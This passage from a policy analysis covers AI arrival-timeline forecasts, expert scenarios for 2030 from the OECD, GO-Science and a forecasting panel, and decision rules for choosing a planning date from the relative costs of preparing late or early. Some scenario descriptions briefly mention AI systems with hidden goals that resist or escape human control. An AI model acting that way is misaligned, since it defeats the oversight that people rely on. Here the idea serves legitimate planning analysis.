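Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve and avoiding the median year if at all possible. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, his fullest version gives the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80% in his reanalysis, 2048 and 2103. It also gives the range of chances that the middle half of the experts gave for each year. Without those ranges, a reader might think most of the experts agreed on 20% for 2048.

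For readers with less time, he suggests saying that the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. This leaves out the disagreement among the experts but keeps the numbers beside the words. In his shortest version, he says only that experts think it is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than giving a single year, but it leaves out the 20% chance before 2048, so an official whose plan ends in 2036 could wrongly conclude that the experts had ruled out arrival during the plan.

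Words such as "most likely" are a poor substitute for probabilities. Ord quotes two statements from early 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In January, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026–2027. In February, he described a similar level of AI as coming "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030. A reader could reasonably take "most likely" to mean a 60% chance and "possibly" to mean 20%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds the same problem in Anthropic's official prediction. Some statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, but others do not.

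In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives a related forecast of the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in 90% of fields. He sees a 25% chance that the gap will be under one year, a 50% chance that it will be under four and a 75% chance that it will be under ten. These numbers fit in one sentence, and they show that the forecast is skewed because the upper figure is six years from the median and the lower figure is only three.

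### When one figure is enough

Decision makers may reply that they need one figure. A budget has to start in some year, and a minister may remember only one number from a briefing. A wide range also lets people pick whichever date suits them, which is harder to do with a single date. Ord expects many ministers to pick in this way, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

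Sometimes one figure really is enough, but the right figure depends on the decision. Suppose an agency must choose when to have safeguards ready. Each year that they are late costs *L*, and each year that they are early costs *E*. Delaying the target by a little saves money if AI has not yet arrived and does harm if it has. The best target is the year *t* at which these balance:

*L* · *F(t)* = *E* · (1 − *F(t)*), so *F(t)* = *E* / (*E* + *L*),

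where *F(t)* is the chance of arrival by year *t*. If being late and being early cost the same, the answer is 50%, and the agency should aim for the median, which was 2030 in Kokotajlo's forecast. If being late costs nine times as much, the answer is 10%, and the target becomes 2027. If being early costs nine times as much, it is 90%, and the target is after 2050.

An analyst can give the agency one date if they know how bad it would be to prepare too early or too late. A single date doesn't work for the public, because readers face different decisions and the median is right only for some of them. A yes-or-no decision calls for a probability instead of a date. An official deciding whether a plan for 2027–2036 should cover the arrival of AI needs the chance of arrival by the end of 2036, which was about 76% in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast.

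### Three honest sentences

Suppose that in March 2026 an agency was deciding whether to keep recruiting caseworkers, who take four years to train. Its director could have received any of these summaries of Kokotajlo's forecast, all of them accurate:

| Summary | Plan it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The most likely year is 2028." | Stop recruiting, because new trainees would qualify in 2030, and spend the money on getting ready for AI. |
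| "It is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2030." | Recruit one last group, who would qualify in 2030, and then stop. |
| "There is about a one in four chance that it will not have arrived by January 2037." | Keep recruiting every year, so that the agency is not left without staff. |

The first plan leaves the agency short of staff if AI arrives after 2028, and Kokotajlo gave that a nearly three in four chance. The second does better, but he gave a 37% chance that AI would arrive after January 2033, when the agency would already have gone more than two years without newly qualified staff. The third probably trains many people for work that AI will soon be able to do, since he gave a 63% chance that it would arrive before January 2033.

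One sentence could have given the director all of this: "In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2029, a 63% chance by January 2033 and a 76% chance by January 2037." It includes the forecaster, the milestone and the date of the forecast, and an analyst can replace the three years with years that matter to the decision. For a panel, a second sentence should give the range covering the middle half of the members' answers for at least one of those years. If the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, the summary should include that assumption.

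Ord bases his account of how people interpret a named year on judgement rather than an experiment, but an agency can test it on its own staff. It could give half of them "2030" and the other half the longer sentence, then ask everyone how likely AI is to arrive by January 2029 and how likely it is to arrive after January 2037. The correct answers are 28% and 24%. If the people who saw only "2030" give answers close to zero for both, the agency should stop circulating single dates.

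## Building reference scenarios from expert views

The official can learn from a date and a probability when AI may arrive, but not who will sell it, how closely people will have to supervise it, or whether claimants will accept it in a benefits office. To cover these questions, governments describe a few possible futures and ask every department to plan with the same set. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) have each published scenarios for AI in 2030. Both drew on experts' views and declined to give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has also written three scenarios for 2030, but it asked people to put numbers on them.

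### Nine interviews and four rates of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) sets out the OECD's scenarios, which build on a review of research on what drives AI progress and what could stop it. For example, it is unclear whether making models larger will keep improving them, whether training in reasoning helps outside mathematics and programming, and whether computing power and investment can keep growing.

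They then interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked each one what AI would reliably do by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, how much human help it would need, and what evidence there was for and against these predictions. A larger OECD expert group reviewed the draft scenarios, which use evidence up to October 2025.

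In *Progress Stalls*, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025 and needs detailed instructions and checking. In *Progress Slows*, it is a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. In *Progress Continues*, it carries out many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction. In *Progress Accelerates*, it matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive work, though its robots usually still lag behind human workers.

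Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster at about 500 knots, antibiotic discoveries slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster. The parallels show that a technology can follow any of the four paths, but not which one AI will follow.

To make the scenarios comparable, Hobbs and colleagues score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. These are five of the nine, with a measure of task length in the last row:

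| | Starting point | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task length | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

The scores are coarse. The language score is 4 in both the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, although the software tasks that AI can complete are 12 times longer in Progress Continues. Task length, measured here at a 50% success rate, shows such differences better.

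Hobbs and colleagues projected task lengths to mid-2030 from METR's measurements. For Progress Stalls, they doubled the 2025 length once. For Progress Continues, they kept the existing rate, which for software was a doubling about every seven months. In Progress Slows each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take

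*D* · (*rⁿ* − 1) / (*r* − 1) months.

There are about 57 months between October 2025 and mid-2030. That is enough time for eight doublings at a steady seven months each, but fewer than five with *r* = 1.3, which explains the gap between 24 days and two days.

Analysts who use these figures should check whether a "day" means 24 hours or a working day. It seems to mean 24 hours, because AI can drive without human help for 10 hours in Progress Slows and for one day in Progress Continues. If so, the 24-day software task is 576 hours of work, or more than three months of ordinary working days for one person.

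When Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. But every expert thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some could imagine AI reaching human level or beyond by 2030, others doubted it would get there for decades, and some thought a stall was possible. They expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistance than in robotics, creativity and long-term planning.

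Progress could also be more uneven than the four main scenarios assume, so each has two variants. In "Forgetful AI", for instance, AI keeps improving except in memory and learning, so it fails at jobs that require it to remember what it learns along the way. An agency with long-running cases might find that variant more useful than the main scenario.

### Thirty-two combinations and a vote

Hobbs and colleagues mainly varied the speed of progress, while GO-Science also varied what people do with AI. In 2023, analysts quickly wrote the first UK set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for that November's AI Safety Summit, with advice from more than 70 experts.

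The analysts started with five *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: how capable AI is, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

To cut these down, the analysts used *morphological analysis*, checking every outcome against every other and discarding combinations that don't make sense. Ruling out one pair of outcomes, such as very weak AI with very heavy use, removes eight of the 32 combinations, because each of the other three factors has two possible outcomes. The analysts ended up with 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

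A probable future could be voted out if it was too similar to another, because the experts were not voting on likelihood. The analysts left out largely favourable futures and any new action by the UK government so that departments could test their own policies. The scenarios were not meant as forecasts, since the analysts thought it implausible that the government would take no new action before 2030.

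In June 2026 the analysts published an update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Reviewers had pointed out that the old factor for use mixed how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The analysts split the two, which gave six factors and doubled the number of possible combinations to 64. Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5:

| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work |
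| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best AI | Many compete, and anyone can afford the best AI |
| Security | AI often escapes human control, and misuse is severe | AI does what people intend, and misuse is less common |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly but unevenly, and limit its autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy with wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers | AI mainly replaces workers |
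| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

The five new scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In two scenarios, progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Public opposition and legal limits hold back its use in "Slow Burn", while cheap, openly available models spread quickly and cause more disruption in "Open Frontier". In two others, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most work in "Augmented Growth", but AI displaces much of the office workforce in "Transformation Economy". In the fifth scenario, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and some systems have hidden goals and resist control.

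The difference between two scenarios on the same trajectory may matter more to the official than the difference between trajectories. AI has the same capability score in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but the agency would lose far more clerical jobs in Open Frontier.

A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than it was in June 2026. GO-Science set its scales relative to current AI and to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so the bottom of the scale is the slowest progress it considered worth planning for. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 in that scenario, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where results are easy to check, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgements.

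The scores therefore can't track progress from one edition to the next. "AI Disappoints", in the 2023 set, also scores 1 for capability, but in that scenario AI has improved only somewhat since the early 2020s.

### Three scenarios with percentages

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's scenarios describe capability alone and leave out how much people use it. For something to count, AI must do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. Murphy and colleagues wrote a page of concrete examples for each scenario, including these:

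| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Nobody outperforms AI |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do it as fast as most people in any American home | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |

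The panellists' 2025 answers, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, were predicted vote shares, a problem that titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out in detail. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios with different respondents between October 2025 and February 2026, and treated the answers as probabilities that add up to 100%. These are the averages:

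| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Karger and colleagues also asked experts what would happen to the economy in each scenario. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, but 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. The answers showed that experts differed over the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less about whether such AI would exist by 2030. An agency worried about jobs might therefore learn more from studying the effects of AI than from refining forecasts of when it will arrive.

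With a probability for each scenario, an analyst can also combine such answers into one probability-weighted average.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. If losses after moderate progress fall somewhere in between, the expected loss is $49–61 billion using the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios and $49–59 billion using the superforecasters'. This calculation is rough because it treats medians as averages and mixes different groups of people. But it suggests that someone budgeting for cybercrime doesn't need to settle whether the economists or the superforecasters are right about AI progress.

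### The case against numbers

GO-Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, and Hobbs and colleagues cite their experts' low confidence in their own predictions. Assigning probabilities to a set of scenarios also poses a technical problem, because they add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios must happen. But GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues say theirs do not cover every possibility.

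A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written. If it specifies outcomes for six factors, and each outcome has an independent 80% chance, all six will occur only about 26% of the time. A reader who finds every detail convincing will probably guess a much higher number.

The panel's surveys avoid both problems by having respondents choose which of the three scenarios fits *best*, even if none fits well. But this means "slow" covers everything from a complete halt to the progress described in that scenario, so a planner can't tell from the economists' 38.6% how likely a stall is.

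The scenario descriptions may also influence the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objects that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. When a survey presents such a future as the slowest option, respondents may treat it as a minimum.

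Connacher Murphy, who helped write the panel's report, replied under Bouchard's post that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse. Bouchard is right that you can't tell how much a question's framing matters by asking only one version of it. Giving half the panel a set of scenarios that begins with a stall would show how much the framing changes the answers.

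A figure such as 38.6% looks more exact than it is. The middle half of the economists' answers for slow progress ranged from 17% to 60%.

### The case for numbers

A scenario set without probabilities can still contain judgements about likelihood. In February, Hobbs and colleagues included a future in which AI stays at its 2025 level. Four months later, GO-Science left that future out, which amounts to deciding that it was too unlikely to plan for. GO-Science also gives its analysts' expectations in words rather than numbers, writing that AI will "likely" become more autonomous by 2030 and that adoption is rapid in most of its futures.

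Readers who get no probabilities are likely to supply their own. Some will take the middle scenario as the forecast, especially when it is called "moderate" or "progress continues". Some will conclude that Take-Off has a 20% chance because it is one of five scenarios, although GO-Science would have had a different number of scenarios if experts had voted for another. A minister who doesn't want to pay for retraining can choose Slow Burn, and nothing in the set shows that this is risky.

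Using an even number of scenarios removes the obvious middle one, but readers still need to know how much weight to give each. The OECD presents four scenarios and reports that its experts expected something like the middle two. It doesn't report how many of the nine experts held that view or how strongly, so readers can't tell whether the outer two deserve a tenth of their attention or half.

Both sides can get most of what they want if analysts give probabilities to *levels of capability* and leave the stories without any. Suppose three levels, *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *c*₃, separate four scenarios, and *C* is the best capability that AI has reached by the end of 2030. Then

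P(second scenario) = P(*C* ≥ *c*₁) − P(*C* ≥ *c*₂),

and the others follow in the same way. In an invented example, a panel gives a 95% chance that AI can complete week-long tasks by then, 60% that it can complete month-long ones and 15% that it matches experts at nearly everything. The four scenarios get 5%, 35%, 45% and 15%. These numbers add up, because AI must end up in exactly one of the four bands, and an analyst can read them straight off the panel's timelines. Each story then illustrates what life in its band might be like, with no claim that the details are probable.

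In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw roughly a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. A percentile label works here because *AI 2027* is mainly about speed. Open Frontier and Slow Burn would be much harder to place on a single scale, since they differ in who controls AI and how people use it. Planners may have to plan for those differences without assigning them probabilities.

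### How quickly the lower scenarios expired

The OECD's lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, was out of date for software almost as soon as it was published. In that scenario, AI in mid-2030 can complete four-hour programming tasks about half the time. GO-Science reports that, by METR's measure, AI had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenario. Even if the true figure were half that, AI would already have passed the scenario's level for 2030.

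AI had also outpaced the Progress Continues scenario. At one doubling every seven months, going from two hours to 12 should have taken about 18 months, from October 2025 to April 2027, but it took about four months.

Progress Slows will probably be overtaken by events too. In that scenario, AI can complete software tasks that take two days, or 48 hours, in mid-2030. If task lengths have grown only at the old rate since February 2026, they reached about 32 hours by December and will pass 48 in the spring of 2027, three years early. In June, GO-Science already saw early signs of AI completing tasks that take weeks.

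AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI can do some university-level mathematics in 2030, and in Progress Slows it reasons at the level of a researcher. Hobbs and colleagues put the best score on FrontierMath at 20% in 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, and AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

A defender of Progress Stalls could point to its variant "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets better at programming and mathematics but not at much else. This variant would explain the progress in mathematics, but not AI that works on its own for 12 hours, because AI in this variant can't link tasks together over long periods. The physical scores may be less out of date. The experts expected robots to improve more slowly, and test results in software and mathematics are weak evidence of whether a robot can clean a kitchen.

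The other sets are becoming outdated too. In the panel's slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take eight hours. METR's 12-hour task length at 50% success suggests that AI had roughly reached that level almost five years early, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. Even GO-Science's update is starting to become outdated. At its lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own. The Navier–Stokes result came three months after the update was published and is hard to reconcile with that description, at least in mathematics.

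AI progress could still stall, but from a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. An analyst can therefore keep the idea behind Progress Stalls and update its details to match what AI can do now. The old details understate what AI can do, so a department that tests a policy against all four OECD scenarios may believe it has covered slow and fast progress equally, when for office work one of the four is already impossible and another may soon be.

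The OECD's numbers also suggest roughly how often to revise the scenarios. Software task length increases 12-fold from Progress Stalls to Progress Slows, and 12-fold again to Progress Continues. At one doubling every seven months, a 12-fold increase takes about 25 months, so even at that rate AI would reach the next scenario's task length roughly every two years. GO-Science took almost three years to replace its 2023 scenarios. CFG, a think tank that has also built AI scenarios with morphological analysis and expert groups, warns that AI's growing role in AI research makes long-range scenario planning even harder.

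The official's agency should therefore print the date of the evidence on the first page of its scenarios and check the lowest scenario against current AI at least once a year. Evidence from October 2025 would be more than a year old when the 2027–2036 plan begins.

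## Choosing between central values and the fast end

An agency with a combined curve and up-to-date scenarios still has to decide which AI arrival date to prepare for. It could plan around the median or prepare for the fast end. The better choice depends on how bad it would be to be late compared with being early. For Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, the best date for having safeguards ready moves from 2030 to 2027 if being late is nine times as bad as being early. This method works for any forecast, but only under assumptions that the planner should check.

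### Where the rule comes from

Let *T* be the year in which AI reaches the milestone and *t* the year in which the agency is ready for it. Each year of lateness costs *a*, and each year of earliness costs *b*. The expected cost of aiming for year *t* is

*C(t)* = *a* · E[max(*t* − *T*, 0)] + *b* · E[max(*T* − *t*, 0)].

Postponing the date slightly costs money if AI has already arrived and saves money if it has not, so the expected cost changes at the rate

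*C′(t)* = *a* · *F(t)* − *b* · (1 − *F(t)*).

This is negative while arrival is still unlikely, so postponing saves money at first. It turns positive later, and the expected cost is lowest where it equals zero:

*F(t)* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If preparing too late is as harmful as preparing too early, the rule gives the median. If it is nine times as harmful, the rule gives the 10% quantile, and if it is 19 times as harmful, the 5% quantile. Only the ratio matters, so an agency can use the rule without estimating the exact harm from either error.

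The result is well known in other fields. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces it to 1970s work by the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), on consumer sales forecasts, argues that the forecast is the whole distribution and that picking one number from it is a decision, which requires stating how bad different errors would be.

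The invented timeline, with its 10% quantile in 2031 and its median in 2041, shows how much the wrong choice can cost. Suppose being late costs the agency $9 million a year and being early costs $1 million a year, so the best date to aim for is the end of 2031. If the agency aims for the end of 2041 instead, it saves $1 million a year for an average of 6.75 years in which AI has not arrived, but loses $9 million a year for an average of 3.25 years in which it has. This leaves it $22.5 million worse off on average. If both errors cost $1 million a year, the best date is the end of 2041, and aiming for the end of 2031 wastes an average of $3.5 million.

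The rule also works when the forecast includes some chance of "never", provided that the quantile exists. If being early is 19 times as bad as being late, the target is the year by which the forecast reaches 95%. A forecast with a 10% chance of "never" has no such year, because it can't rise above 90%, so an agency using it should not prepare unless the forecast changes.

### When being late costs the same however late you are

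The derivation assumes that being two years late does twice as much harm as being one year late. That seems reasonable for an agency that pays for temporary staff until its new systems work, but it poorly describes a single disaster, such as an attack on an unprotected database, which may do all its damage in the first week.

Suppose that arrival before the agency is ready causes one loss of *K*, and that each year of being ready early still costs *b*. The agency should then be ready once

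*f(t)* / (1 − *F(t)*) ≥ *b* / *K*,

where *f(t)* is the probability of arrival per year. The left-hand side is the yearly chance of arrival if AI has not arrived yet. In the invented timeline, it is about 2% until the end of 2031 and more than 4% after that. If readiness costs $1 million a year and the disaster would cost $30 million, the threshold is 3.3%, so the agency should be ready by the end of 2031. If the disaster would cost more than $50 million, the threshold is below 2% and the agency should be ready as soon as it can. The median plays no part in this calculation.

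An agency that needs three years to build safeguards and wants them by the end of 2031 has to start by the end of 2028. If that date has already passed, the agency should start now. An even earlier forecast wouldn't change when it starts but might change what it builds, since a weaker safeguard that takes six months could be more useful than a strong one that takes three years. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, so they would begin immediately with whatever can be done quickly. Zvi is more pessimistic and has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

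### Preparing for a level instead of a date

A planner with a capability forecast has to choose a level of AI to prepare for. Let *C* be the best capability that AI will have in 2036 and *x* the level that the agency's safeguards can handle. Each unit of shortfall costs *a*, and each unit of unneeded protection costs *b*. Raising *x* by one unit saves *a* if AI turns out to be more capable than that and wastes *b* if it does not. The two balance when

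P(*C* ≤ *x*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If falling short is nine times as bad as overpreparing by the same amount, the agency should prepare for the 90% quantile of capability. This quantile is at the fast end of the forecasts, as the 10% quantile is for dates.

The invented panel in the section on scenarios gave a 60% chance that AI could complete month-long tasks by the end of 2030 and a 15% chance that it would match experts at nearly everything. If preparing too little is as bad as preparing too much, an agency should prepare for AI that can do month-long tasks but falls short of experts. If preparing too little is four times as bad, the agency should prepare for the level that AI has a 20% chance of exceeding, which is still below expert level. If it is nine times as bad, the agency needs safeguards that work against AI at least as good as experts, because the chance of such AI is above 10%.

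The best quantile is the same whether the planner measures shortfall and surplus in hours or in doublings, because any scale that keeps the levels in the same order gives the same quantile. The planner therefore doesn't need a natural unit of capability, which doesn't exist. Going from two-hour to four-hour tasks may matter as much as going from two-week to four-week tasks. The losses from shortfall and surplus do have to be measured on the same scale.

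### The rule applied to a survey

Suppose an agency takes as its forecast the combined HLMI curve that Grace and colleagues published from the 2023 survey. With the 20% and 80% years that Adamczewski reads from that curve, the rule gives these dates:

| Cost of a year late compared with a year early | Quantile | Date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 2027 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 2031 |
| Equal | 50% | 2047 |
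| 1 to 4 | 80% | 2110 |

If being late is four times as bad as being early, the planning date is 16 years earlier than if the two are equally bad. If being late is nine times as bad, the date moves only four more years earlier. An agency therefore needs to know whether being late is clearly worse than being early, but not whether it is four or nine times worse. If being early is four times as bad as being late, the date moves 63 years later, because the curve is much flatter at later dates.

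People who disagree about the median may disagree much less about the fast end. *Broad Timelines* gives Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI as three to 100 years from March 2026. This table compares three forecasts, though each has its own milestone:

| | 9 to 1 | Equal | 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
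| AI researchers, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | After 2110 |

The medians of these three forecasts span 17 years, but their 10% dates span only two. If a committee's members hold these forecasts and agree that preparing too late is nine times as bad as preparing too early, they can agree on a plan without settling whose median is right.

Individual researchers also differ by fewer years at the fast end. When AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10% chance, the middle 70% of answers ran from two to 20 years, according to Adamczewski's tables, a much narrower range than for an even chance. Question wording also changes the answers less, by about five years for a 10% chance compared with about 20 for an even chance. But a five-year difference can still matter a lot to an agency that needs three years to prepare.

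The method of combining forecasts can matter at both the fast and slow ends. For experts A and B in the earlier example, the linear pool and quantile averaging give dates about two years apart if being late is nine times as bad as being early, and about 14 years apart if being early is nine times as bad as being late. The method can matter even more when a panel is divided. In the divided panel described earlier, the mean chance of arrival by 2036 was 41% and the median was 1%. If being late is four times as bad as being early, an agency should be ready by the time the chance of arrival reaches 20%. An agency that uses the mean should therefore be ready before 2036, but one that uses the median can wait.

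With that fourfold ratio, Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey gives 2048 instead of 2031, partly because it uses the median and partly because it merges HLMI with full automation of labour. With equal costs, using the mean or the median makes little difference for HLMI alone, because the two curves cross near the middle. An agency planning for the fast end therefore has to check the method of combining forecasts more carefully than an agency planning for the median.

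Low quantiles also go out of date quickly. The survey's 10% date is now only weeks away and HLMI has not arrived. A planner who still wants to use the 2023 curve should remove the probability that has already passed:

*F*(*t*, given no arrival yet) = [*F(t)* − *F*(now)] / [1 − *F*(now)].

If about 10% of the old curve's probability fell in years that have already passed, the new 10% quantile is the year in which that curve reaches 19%, or about 2031. This correction ignores what researchers have learned since 2023, so a newer forecast is better if one exists.

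### Harm that depends on when AI arrives

So far, we have treated a year of lateness as equally harmful whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2048. But early arrival may be more dangerous in itself, because developers and governments would have less time to prepare. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 75% chance that it arrives late, with a 5% risk. The chance of early arrival and catastrophe is 25% × 30% = 7.5%, and the chance of late arrival and catastrophe is 75% × 5% = 3.75%. Early arrival accounts for two thirds of the total risk of 11.25%, even though late arrival is three times as likely.

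If *p* is the chance of early arrival and *r*ₑ and *r*ₗ are the two risks, the odds that a catastrophe follows early arrival are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] · (*r*ₑ / *r*ₗ).

If early arrival is one-third as likely as late arrival but six times as dangerous, it accounts for twice as much of the risk (1/3 × 6 = 2). With the same likelihoods, early arrival accounts for most of the risk whenever it is more than three times as dangerous as late arrival.

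A planner can apply the same idea to a whole timeline. Suppose that, in the invented timeline, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if AI arrives by the end of 2031, 15% if it arrives between 2032 and 2036, and 5% if it arrives between 2037 and 2056. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the last 10% of the forecast means AI never arrives. The overall risk is then 9.5%, and half of it comes from arrivals before about spring 2034, more than seven years before the median arrival date. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe should therefore pay more attention to the early 2030s than someone planning school places, even if both accept the same forecast.

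This argument depends on the two risk figures, which nobody has measured. Lifland and colleagues give reasons to expect a high risk from arrival in 2027. They think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. But late arrival could be dangerous too. Ord points out that by 2035 export controls may have pushed China into building a leading chip industry, a war over Taiwan may have cut off the West's main supply of chips, and people who warned about AI may have lost their influence because nothing had happened. If the risk after late arrival is 10% instead of 5%, early arrival accounts for half of the total risk, and at 15% it accounts for 40%.

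Estimates of near-term danger vary widely, even among people who worry about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Most people in the same community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. Outsiders also can't check the strongest recent evidence for the fast end, because Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report before publication. Planners should treat the risk figures as assumptions and check whether the plan still works when those figures change.

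Even if most of the danger comes from early arrival, a given effort may prevent more harm in a late-arrival future, depending on how much it can change the outcome in each case. Planners also have to avoid counting the danger twice. If early arrival makes lateness more expensive, that expense belongs in *a*. For a target year *t*, *a* should be averaged only over arrivals before *t*, because those are the ones for which the agency would be late. Suppose each year of lateness costs $6 million for arrivals before 2037 and $1 million for later ones, while each year of earliness costs $1 million. The best quantile is then 1/7, or about 14%, which falls in late 2032 on the invented timeline. Once *a* includes the danger of early arrival, the agency should not move the date again for that reason. It also should not move the date because past forecasts were too slow if the curve already allows for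 that.

### RAND's arguments about unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for giving short timelines extra weight. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators might act chaotically, and a country might lose ground to rivals with a more coherent strategy. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, the apparent downside is that they hired technical staff and built ways to test and monitor AI earlier than they needed to, though these would be useful anyway.

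In the rule's terms, this is a claim that *a* is large and *b* is small. One reader of *Broad Timelines* makes a similar claim about people's work. The reader expects projects aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones and usually to do little harm there, while projects aimed at long timelines transfer less well to short ones. If a preparation has a net benefit in every year, *b* is zero or negative and there is no reason to wait for any quantile.

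Sarma and colleagues, however, point out that money and staff assigned to speculative scenarios aren't available for solving present problems or speeding up useful applications. Badly designed or premature rules can also do harm. Large companies can afford the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups, and barriers to open-source development would concentrate power in a few AI companies. Rules might also prevent people from using current AI for defence, or discourage research whose loss nobody will notice. These harms are spread out and often delayed, so officials tend to notice them less than a vivid disaster with an obvious culprit.

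For Sarma and colleagues, the choice depends on the policy. They think security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches a government unprepared would do far more harm than testing facilities built too soon. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so governments need access to models before release. But they would support research, infrastructure and training continuously, regardless of the forecasts, because research programmes take years to mature and stopping and starting is expensive. On jobs and wages, they would have governments respond mostly to effects they can observe.

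Their advice on security does not define "plausible". A 2% chance and a 10% chance by a given year are both plausible, but the invented timeline reaches them four years apart. The cost rule can set the threshold. If a government believes that being caught unprepared costs 19 times as much as preparing too soon, it should use the 5% quantile. If it believes the ratio is four, it should use the 20% quantile. Officials will disagree about the ratio, but their disagreement will be about something that affects the plan.

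### Three objections

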